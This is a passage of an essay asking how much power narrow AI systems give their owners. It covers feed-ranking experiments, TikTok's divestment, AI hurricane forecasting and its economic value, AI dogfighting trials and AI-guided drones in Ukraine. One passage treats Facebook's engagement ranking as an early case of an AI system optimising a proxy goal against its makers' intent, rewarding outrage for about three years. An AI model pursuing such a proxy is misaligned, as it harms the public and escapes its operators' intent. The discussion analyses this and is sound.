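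Researchers on the same project also removed political adverts from the feeds of about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users for the six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or polarisation. Campaigns had used the adverts mostly to raise money and mobilise existing supporters, so the result doesn't show that targeted persuasion could never work. It does suggest that skill at selling products doesn't transfer easily to elections.

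#### Reranking hostile posts

The second team, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), worked without a platform's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, later published in *Science*, they recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install a browser extension. When a participant opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

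The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Participants then rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their own control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals reach almost to zero, so the true effects could be very small.

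According to Piccardi and colleagues, Americans' feelings towards the other party have typically taken about three years to change by two points. A change that large in one week is impressive, but we don't know how long it lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

The changes had no statistically significant effect on how much people used X, but the study was too small to show that a platform could reduce hostility without people using it less. For instance, people who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even a difference that large could have been due to chance.

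#### Turning X's ranking on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking rather than one designed by researchers. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could measure the effects of starting to use the ranked feed separately from the effects of stopping.

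Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations. If views follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. People who switched the other way showed no significant change on any of these questions. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

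Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people chose to follow explain this. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and if they had switched back, those activists' posts would still have appeared in their chronological feeds. Those feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

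#### Why the results differ

This asymmetry could explain much of the difference between the X results and those from 2020. Almost everyone in the 2020 experiments had already spent years with ranked feeds, which may have shaped whom they followed and what they believed. Turning the ranking off for three months would not undo that. Removing an algorithm can therefore have no measurable effect even if the algorithm affected people when they first encountered it.

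The explanation is plausible but not proven. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. X makes the ranked feed the default, so these participants had probably chosen to avoid it and may have reacted to it differently from most people. The effects also seem to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views barely changing.

The experiments also measured different things. Opinions on a current news story can probably change faster than party loyalty, as the University of St.Gallen suggests in its account of the study. Piccardi and colleagues did find that feelings towards the other party changed, perhaps because they targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against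 misinformation around the 2020 election, so its ranked feed may have shown less misinformation than usual during the experiments.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few people while everyone else's stayed the same, so they can't show what happens when politicians and journalists adapt to an algorithm, or what a decade of ranked feeds does to a country. They suggest that a feed can move some opinions a little, but they don't support the idea that its owner can make people believe whatever it likes.

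A small effect on enough people can still matter. In 2010 Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had already done so. Researchers estimated that it led to 340,000 extra votes. Facebook showed the same message to supporters of every party, but it could have shown it only to supporters of one.

### What did governments do about it?

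The US and Chinese governments both treated TikTok's recommender as a strategic asset. In 2020 China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of controlled exports, so ByteDance needed permission to sell it abroad. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business or see the app banned.

American officials feared that China's government might obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users or secretly influence what they saw. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, but it relied on the risk to users' data, not the risk of manipulation. The US government had presented no public evidence that China had manipulated the feed in the United States.

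President Trump postponed enforcement several times, and in January 2026 a joint venture took over the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each received 15%, while ByteDance kept 19.9%. The new company is responsible for retraining the recommender on American data, which Oracle stores. ByteDance kept its role in advertising and online shopping.

TikTok's popularity probably helped it survive that long, since banning an app that half the country uses is unpopular and Trump believed the app had helped him with young voters. But having the best-known recommender in the world did not prevent the U.S. government from taking most of TikTok's American business from its owner.

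Competition cases have had mixed results. In 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 another found that it had done so in parts of the advertising technology market. The judge in the search case barred exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Meta won its case in November 2025, when a judge found that it faced real competition from TikTok and YouTube. The rulings against Google were mainly about its contracts and control of marketplaces, which suggests that better prediction alone didn't secure its position.

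Cases about children have been more expensive for Meta. In August 2026 it agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to about $18.6 billion over social media and teenagers' mental health. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that the payments run over a decade and depend partly on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal.

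At its current rate, Meta takes in $18.6 billion from advertising in 27 days and $25 billion in 36, so neither sum threatens its existence. But governments can clearly hurt the company, since the youth-safety agreement cut its operating profit for the quarter from $22.9 billion to $13 billion.

### Who held the power?

The owners of these systems held most of the power, since they decided what the systems optimised and received the money. In February 2023, after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl got more views than one by Elon Musk, engineers at Twitter reportedly multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000. Meta is using its advertising income to pay for general AI. It expects to spend $135–145 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2026, and in October it released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model. Ad-targeting systems may therefore give their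 owners influence over a much more powerful technology.

The public got free services and, in some cases, more relevant adverts. Small businesses gained a cheap way to find customers but now depend on a few platforms to reach them.

However, some of the systems' effects were unintended. From 2017 Facebook's ranking weighted emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as heavily as likes, because the company saw reactions as a sign that a post mattered to people. In 2018 it changed the feed again to favour posts that started conversations between friends and family. Its own researchers later found that the ranking rewarded outrage. Political parties in Europe complained that they had to post more attacks to reach voters, and one Polish party reportedly increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

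On one reading, this is an ordinary side effect of business, like pollution from a factory. The ranking program had no goal concerning Polish politics. People at Facebook chose the weights, learned of the harm and could change them. In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero. According to internal documents that journalists published a year later, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

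On the other reading, this was an early, mild case of an AI system pursuing a goal different from its makers'. Facebook wanted people to have worthwhile conversations, but the program could only count reactions and comments, and it selected posts that produced them. Through billions of small choices, it changed the behaviour of political parties in several countries without any agency of its own. Facebook took about three years to fix the problem despite employees' warnings, partly because managers feared losing engagement.

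Both readings fit the facts and differ mainly on what counts as power. The ranking system changed outcomes that people cared about, which is part of what power means, but it could not stop Facebook from changing it. It is more worrying that Facebook, despite having full control, left the system running for three years because the system made money and its harm was hard to measure.

X provides a similar example. Gauthier and colleagues note that its algorithm already favoured right-wing posts before Musk bought the company. Twitter's own researchers reported this in 2021 for six of the seven countries they studied but could not explain it.

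## What are better AI weather forecasts worth, and to whom?

Google's hurricane model predicts the paths of storms better than the official American forecasts do, and Google gives it away. The model probably saves lives and money, but Google receives very little of that money. By contrast, Google earns tens of billions of dollars a quarter from predicting which adverts people will click.

### How an AI forecast works

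To make a conventional forecast, a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how conditions in each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. An AI model does not solve these equations. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), told Michigan Public (2025) that such models use no physics and rely on patterns in past weather too subtle for a person to extract.

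*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's hurricane model. The model uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Each state contains roughly 87 million numbers, including wind, temperature and humidity at 13 heights, on a global grid of points about 28 km apart. The whole forecast takes about a minute on one of Google's chips.

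The model also takes in random numbers, so each run gives a slightly different forecast. In 2026 Google DeepMind ran it 1,000 times for each storm. If 300 of those forecasts show hurricane winds in a town, the chance of such winds there is about 30%.

Google DeepMind trained the model mainly on an archive of global weather from 1979 to early 2018. Sampled every six hours, that period yields only about 57,000 snapshots. AlphaGo Zero could generate training data by playing millions of games against itself in three days, but nobody can rerun the weather, so the model depends on measurements that public agencies collected over decades.

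The AI model also depends on physics. The archive comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, which used a physical model to combine scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. ECMWF produces a similar picture of current conditions several times a day, and the AI model starts its forecast from that. AI has therefore replaced the step that predicts tomorrow's weather from today's, but not the satellites and balloons that collect the observations or the physical model that combines them.

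### How accurate are the forecasts?

Google DeepMind's first prominent weather model, GraphCast, beat ECMWF's main physical model on about 90% of 1,380 measures in 2023. GenCast, which followed in 2024, produced a range of possible forecasts and beat ECMWF's equivalent system on 97% of measures. ECMWF began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025, alongside the physical one. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% and a cut of about a thousandfold in the energy needed to make a forecast.

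Hurricanes were harder to forecast. Alet and colleagues note that standard global models had very little skill at predicting a storm's strength, partly because their grids are too coarse to capture the strongest winds. Throughout 2025, ECMWF's AI model forecast strength less accurately than if it had assumed a typical storm. In August 2026, ECMWF added a second AI system that learns to correct the first one's errors. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that this cut the error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 storms.

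WeatherNext Cyclones avoids most of the problem because its developers also trained it on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and size are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That improvement would normally take about a decade. Nobody fully understands how the model predicts strength so well from such a coarse grid.

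Those results come from storms in 2023 and 2024, but the model has also done well in live use. In the NHC's review of the 2025 Atlantic season, it "slightly outperformed" the official forecasts of storms' paths at 12 to 72 hours and was about as good on strength, according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*. Its lead on paths grew in 2026. Lowry reports that by 6 September the model was beating the official path forecasts in the Atlantic and Pacific by as much as 30% at five days. It was still only level with the official forecasts on strength.

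The only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, Isaias, struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that physical models initially favoured Louisiana. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the two leading physical systems also predicted landfall at least a day too late, while Google DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours three days ahead.

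Isaias is only one hurricane, a tiny sample, but the 2026 season's figures cover many more storms because the Pacific had a record number of hurricanes that year. Neither source is fully independent, since Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, and the NHC's former science officer, who founded the firm that analysed Isaias, both co-wrote Google DeepMind's paper. But the NHC had no obvious reason to overstate the model's performance in its review of 2025.

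The NHC's forecasters can see the AI model's prediction before they issue their own, so comparing the two is a little odd. Lowry explains that the forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for consistency. A model's predicted path for a storm may shift sharply every six hours, and officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists also decide which models to trust for a given storm, and use live aircraft and satellite data to judge its structure. The official forecast could therefore be the better one to act on even if it is less accurate on average.

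### Can AI see much further ahead than people?

In 2022 Grace guessed that AI probably couldn't predict the weather much further out than humans, because the atmosphere is chaotic. In chaotic systems, small errors grow roughly exponentially at first. If an error doubles every d days, starts at e and makes the forecast useless when it reaches E, the forecast is useful for

d × log₂(E/e)

days. Suppose d is two days and E is 16 times e, which gives eight useful days. Halving the initial error adds only two more. Cutting it by 90% adds less than seven.

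The results so far partly support Grace. Alet and colleagues found that, across many weather variables and forecasts of up to ten days, their model could predict on average 26 hours further ahead than ECMWF's physical system with the same accuracy. For hurricanes, going from two days to three is a 50% improvement, which seems like a lot. But at ten days an extra day adds only about 10%, and nobody can yet give a reliable daily forecast for next month.

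She is also comparing AI with people who have supercomputers. Without supercomputers, human forecasters would be far behind both AI and physics-based models, and they were already far behind the physics-based ones long before GraphCast.

The limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted may be longer than the traditional estimate of about two weeks. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions using knowledge of how the weather turned out, and it then made skilful predictions more than 30 days ahead. No forecaster could do this in real time, and the adjustments may have compensated for flaws in GraphCast as well as errors in the data. Still, the experiment suggests that better observations could bring larger gains than Grace expected.

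### When is a forecast worth anything?

A forecast has no practical value unless someone acts differently because of it. Suppose that protecting a warehouse from a hurricane costs C, and that a hit on the unprotected warehouse costs L. If the chance of a hit is p, the expected loss without protection is pL. The owner should therefore protect the warehouse when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

For example, suppose a warehouse has an L of $100,000 and protection prevents the whole loss. Of every 100 storms that threaten it, 10 hit. The old forecast gives a warning for 30 of them, including 9 of the 10 that hit. A better forecast catches the same 9 with only 15 warnings. The chance of a hit after a warning is therefore 30% with the old forecast and 60% with the better one.

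The table shows the average cost per storm for three owners who face different costs of protection. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Cost of protection | Protect if chance exceeds | No forecast | Old forecast | Better forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $1,600 | $1,300 | $200 |
| $20,000 | 20% | $10,000 | $7,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| $70,000 | 70% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 |

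The second owner gains $3,000 per storm from the better forecast because it cuts false alarms from 21 to 6 in every 100 storms. The first gains only $300, since false alarms cost this owner little. The third gains nothing, because even a 60% chance doesn't justify spending $70,000.

Alet and colleagues evaluate their forecasts with a measure of this kind called relative economic value, which is the saving from a forecast divided by the saving from a perfect one. For the second owner, the old forecast scores 3,000/8,000, or 37.5%, and the better one scores 75%. The same forecast has a different score for each owner, so its worth can't be given as a single number.

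An extra day of warning can likewise be very valuable to a hospital that needs three days to move its patients, but worth little to someone who needs an afternoon to board up the windows. It doesn't help a family that has no car and nowhere to go, unless somebody else uses the time to send a bus.

### What have better forecasts saved?

*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) covers the 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. Molina and Rudik first checked whether anyone acts on the forecasts. Counties that expected hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection than counties that expected weaker winds.

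They then compared counties that had similar wind and rain but forecasts of different accuracy. When a forecast underestimated the wind by 10 metres per second, enough to put a storm up to two categories too low, damage in a county was $220 million higher and federal recovery spending $20 million higher. To value better forecasts, they estimated how damage and recovery costs rise with the square of the forecast error. This method doesn't require data on what each household spent on protection, which would be almost impossible to collect.

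Molina and Rudik estimate that forecast improvements since 2007 cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. That is more than the US government's 2015 budget for weather forecasting. The dollar figure is uncertain, since an earlier version of their paper gave it as $5 billion, with the same 19%.

Nearly all of these savings came before AI models. If Google DeepMind's decade of progress were worth as much per year as progress in the fifteen years to 2022, it would save about $1.3 billion per hurricane. This estimate is probably too high, because Molina and Rudik valued forecasts of wind speed, and the AI model has so far only matched the NHC at forecasting storms' strength. But it predicts their paths better, which should still help show which counties will get the strongest winds.

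Ordinary temperature forecasts also affect how many people die. Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine (2023) compared American deaths on days with similar temperatures but different forecast errors. More people died when the forecast had been too mild, presumably because they had not prepared for the heat or cold. Forecasts that were too extreme did not save enough lives to offset this, so smaller errors in both directions would reduce deaths. The researchers estimate that halving the errors would save about 2,200 lives a year and be worth $112 billion to the public over the rest of the century.

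### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Many Indian farmers depend on the monsoon to water their crops and must decide what to plant before they know when it will arrive. If they sow after a few early showers and a dry spell follows, the seedlings can die. If the rains come late, the growing season is shorter and some crops may not be worth planting.

Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues tested whether a forecast would change these decisions. In 2022 they randomly assigned 250 villages in the state of Telangana to receive a forecast of the monsoon's arrival, an offer of insurance or neither. The forecast came from an older method rather than one of the new AI models. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected cut the area they planted by about a fifth. Those who got good news spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. The forecast was useful because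 it led some farmers to invest more and others less, so an average across all of them would have hidden much of its effect.

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks before the rains were due. The forecasts combined historical rainfall records with ECMWF's AI model and Google's NeuralGCM, which is part physics and part machine learning. That year the monsoon began early and then stalled for about 20 days, which the forecasts had predicted.

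In telephone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. People may exaggerate how far they followed official advice, and the rollout had no control group to show whether the changes helped. But even a small benefit per farmer would add up. An average gain of $5 (an invented figure) would total $190 million, and text messages cost very little to send.

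### Who captures the value?

The public gets most of the value of better AI weather forecasts, in lives saved, homes protected and crops planted at the right time. Governments also spend less on disaster recovery.

Energy traders can profit more directly. A trader who learns before others that tomorrow will be calm can buy electricity today, before the price rises to reflect the lack of wind power. Most of that profit comes from whoever sold too cheaply, and it disappears once everyone has the same forecast. Better forecasts can also produce real savings, for example by letting grid operators keep fewer backup power stations running when they know how much wind and sunshine to expect. Traders keep their results private, so it is hard to say how much AI forecasts have earned them.

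Insurers can't use a three-day forecast to price a policy that runs for a year. They gain mainly when customers use it to protect their property and so make smaller claims, and competition may lead insurers to pass on some of that saving through lower premiums.

Google gets some cloud customers, better weather information in its own products and a good reputation, but it would struggle to get much more. One person's use of a hurricane warning doesn't leave less for anyone else, and a warning does the most good when everybody hears it. Keeping it from people who hadn't paid would be difficult and indefensible. ECMWF and the US government run their own AI models, so a high price would send many customers elsewhere. In August 2026 Google DeepMind released the code and trained weights of WeatherNext Cyclones for anyone to use.

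The model has not brought Google much authority either. The NHC issues the official forecasts, and local officials decide whether to order an evacuation. Google DeepMind tells readers to consult their local weather agency for warnings.

Google could gain more leverage if public agencies came to rely on its models and let their own decline. The NHC already has an agreement to develop models with the company, and by September 2026 Google DeepMind was running an experimental WeatherNext 3, which was not part of the August release. But an agency that lost access could use the released version or ECMWF's model instead, and Google would still need the public observations that every forecast starts from.

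## Have AI dogfighting victories brought military advantage?

In air combat, unlike in hurricane forecasting, one side's gain is the other's loss. A narrow AI that outflies expert fighter pilots could therefore give its owner the power to defeat an enemy. An AI agent beat an American F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights in August 2020, but in mid-2026 the US Air Force was still testing such agents in F-16s with a pilot on board.

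### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether AI could learn the basic manoeuvres of a dogfight, or close-range air battle. Eight teams took part, including Lockheed Martin and a four-person firm. DeMay, White and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University helped build the contest's simulator, which they describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). The simulator ran faster than real time and used open-source software to calculate how an F-16 responds to its controls.

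The simulated jets had no real guns. Each one damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the formula:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

Here d is the distance in feet. A jet 500 feet away took damage five times as fast as one 2,500 feet away. The cone was about 105 feet wide at its far end but only 17 feet wide at 500 feet, which made close shots harder to aim. A jet lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet.

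The winning agent was Falco, from a small company called Heron Systems. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Heron trained it by trial and error for about five weeks, against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the plane. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, thought this variety enabled Falco to beat any opponent. The article says Falco had the equivalent of 30 years of flying experience, but also mentions billions of dogfights. These figures are inconsistent, since a billion one-minute fights would take 1,900 years. The billions were probably individual decisions.

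Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many of its rivals seemed to adjust theirs 50 times a second. Bell said the slower rate helped Falco fly more smoothly. When Falco and Lockheed's agent flew straight at each other, Falco kept its nose on the target for fractions of a second longer, and it won the final by 16 kills to 4.

Falco then fought a pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with over 2,000 hours in the F-16. Falco won all five fights, mostly with shots fired as the jets first met. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour would cross the scoring zone in 1.4 seconds, leaving a person very little time to aim. Banger lasted longer in each round but never hit Falco, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Five fights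 are a small sample, but Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0.

### What favoured the machine?

Falco knew the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft at every moment. A real fighter has to estimate these from error-prone sensors that an enemy can jam or deceive. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. This information mattered a great deal because Falco won through precise aiming, which needs precise data.

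The fights also left out missiles and the safety rules used in training, which forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and restrict head-on gunshots. Both sides routinely broke these rules in the simulator, but Banger told Aviation Week that he was uncomfortable doing so and that the AI exploited this. The rules would not apply in a real war, so some of Falco's advantage was genuine. But a real head-on attack can end in a collision, and Falco, unlike a pilot, had no life to lose. An air force might accept that risk with a cheap drone, but is unlikely to accept it with an F-16 and its pilot.

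Some conditions helped Banger. He sat in a chair, so he did not endure the g-forces of tight turns. He could also change tactics between fights, while Falco could not learn during the event. In the last fight he descended toward the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier agents had crashed in almost half of defensive situations, but Falco stayed above the limit and won.

In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Dan Javorsek accurately said that the AI had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment".

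### From the simulator to real aircraft

In December 2022, AI agents began flying the X-62A, an F-16 converted for experiments, against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the official Air Force account, says the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other and the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights.

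Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials refused to say whether the AI or the human pilot won, citing "national security reasons". They said the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But those simulations had no rules to stop the AI from overloading the airframe, and engineers had to add them before the real dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

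The closest thing to a public score is the account of Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in the X-62A in May 2024. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024), he calls the contest "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience, and says the AI would have done better against a less experienced one. This is one passenger's impression of about a dozen encounters, but Kendall was enthusiastic about the technology and had no obvious reason to play down its performance, so the AI probably did not dominate that day as Falco had.

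Flying with real sensor data took longer to achieve. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards a T-38 jet, making 27 intercepts in eight flights. Intercepting a jet is easier than outfighting one, but unlike Falco, this agent had to handle real sensor data.

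In Europe, the defence company Helsing (2025) used self-play to train an agent called Centaur for combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. Centaur first flew a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, on 28 May 2025, according to Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025). Six days later it faced a Gripen D flown by a human pilot. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Centaur manoeuvred using data from the aircraft's own sensors and signalled to its pilot when to fire simulated missiles. The flights showed that Centaur could operate in a real fighter, but not that it could beat a good pilot.

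### Can a drone race without a perfect simulator?

Drone racing is a cleaner test of the move from simulator to reality, because the results are public and no pilot is on board. In June 2022, the University of Zurich's drone Swift won 15 of its 25 races against human champions. It worked out its position from its own camera and motion sensors, and reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert human pilots. Swift was faster overall but coped badly when something went wrong. Four of its ten defeats came from colliding with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from flying more slowly.

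Swift raced on a track its developers had set up, but in April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won at an event in Abu Dhabi run by other people. It used a single forward-facing camera, reached 96 km/h and beat three former champions in a knockout contest. Its neural network sent commands directly to the motors, without a conventional controller.

An AI pilot can therefore remain superhuman outside the simulator, at least on a course known in advance. But fighter developers can't crash many F-16s while they correct their software, as racing teams can with drones. They also have to prepare the AI for enemy pilots who try to avoid detection, rather than for gates in known positions.

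### How much does close manoeuvring matter?

Guns had become a minor weapon in air combat long before AlphaDogfight. John Stillion of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, compiled records of more than 1,450 air-to-air victories since 1965. Guns accounted for about 65% of victories in the late 1960s but only about 5% of those between 1990 and 2002.

In May 2025 a Pakistani fighter shot down an Indian Rafale with a Chinese missile from about 200 km away, according to Reuters. At that distance, better dogfighting skills would not have helped the Rafale's pilot. Indian pilots reportedly believed they were out of range, because their intelligence services had put the missile's range at around 150 km. Pakistani officials also credited electronic jamming and a network that combined data from several sensors.

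A simple calculation shows how little close combat might contribute. If a fraction s of fights take place at close range, the overall chance of winning is

s × P(win at close range) + (1 − s) × P(win at long range)

Suppose two air forces are evenly matched and s is 10%. An agent that wins every close fight raises its side's overall chance from 50% to 55%. A better radar or missile that raises the chance at long range from 50% to 60% does more, bringing the total to 59%. (The numbers are invented.)

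This may understate the value of good flying, since manoeuvring also helps aircraft dodge missiles. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had practised evading missiles on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* (2026). Close fights could also become more common if both sides fly stealthy aircraft that can't detect each other until they are near.

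But much of air power doesn't involve fighters shooting at each other. In Ukraine, ground-launched missiles have kept both air forces from flying freely over enemy territory. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones launched from trucks. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten warplanes, while Ukraine claimed to have hit 41.

### What is the US buying?

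The main American attempt to turn AI piloting into military power is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is building uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44 (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). The target is now at least 500 aircraft by 2032, which is more than in other recent plans (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). In 2024, the Air Force expected to field over a thousand within a decade.

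The Air Force buys the software separately so that it can replace a jet's AI without replacing the jet. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, reports that six companies were selected to supply the software, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* describes a continuing competition among three. Separate purchasing makes it harder for any one AI developer to gain much power over the Air Force.

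Kendall wanted each CCA to cost between a quarter and a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $20–30 million. He also said CCAs were more suited to long-range attacks than to dogfights. In December 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that an FQ-42 prototype had launched an AIM-120, a missile designed for use beyond visual range, in a test.

The plan is for software to fly these jets and carry out tasks while a human pilot in another aircraft decides what the group should do. The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot, so the human role could shrink without a policy change.

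CCAs may bring more advantage through numbers than through skill. In a classic model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, every aircraft can fire at every enemy, and a force's strength is

quality × number²

Doubling the number of aircraft is then worth as much as making each one four times as effective. Real air battles are more complicated, and extra jets are little use without enough missiles, fuel and repair crews. But the model helps explain why an air force might want hundreds of competent AI pilots more than a few brilliant ones. Training an F-16 pilot costs over $5 million, while software can be copied to another aircraft for almost nothing.

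### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Military AI has had clearer effects in Ukraine, where it performs a much simpler task than Falco did. A soldier usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Jamming often breaks the radio link near the target, and hills can block it as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the soldier selects a target on the screen while the link still works. The software then tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

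Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that AI guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its chance of hitting the target. With invented prices of $500 for a drone and $100 for guidance, raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% would cut the average cost of a hit from about $3,300 to $800. A higher hit rate also lets a unit attack more targets with the same number of crews.

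These hit rates do not come from controlled trials, and results vary greatly between units. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served with a Ukrainian drone team, reported that 43% of its missions hit the intended target. Starting from that rate, guidance would cut the cost of a hit by about a third, from $1,160 to $800, which is a worthwhile but much smaller saving.

AI also deserves only a small part of the credit for drones' impact in the war in Ukraine. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. But in 2024 Ukraine produced nearly two million drones and bought only about 10,000 that were AI-enhanced. Orders for AI guidance kits grew in 2025, when the American company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by connecting drones to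 their pilots with many kilometres of thin optical fibre.

None of this guidance software has to be superhuman. A skilled pilot with a clear video feed could probably steer at least as well, but the software runs on board the drone, so it keeps working when the pilot loses the feed.

Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images and other data, was worse than people at identifying tanks when Bloomberg reported on it in 2024. Soldiers correctly identified 84%, while Maven identified about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Yet American forces used it to help choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. An officer told Bloomberg he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Speed made the system useful despite its errors, but faster approval also leaves officers less time to notice when Maven has mistaken a civilian vehicle for a tank.

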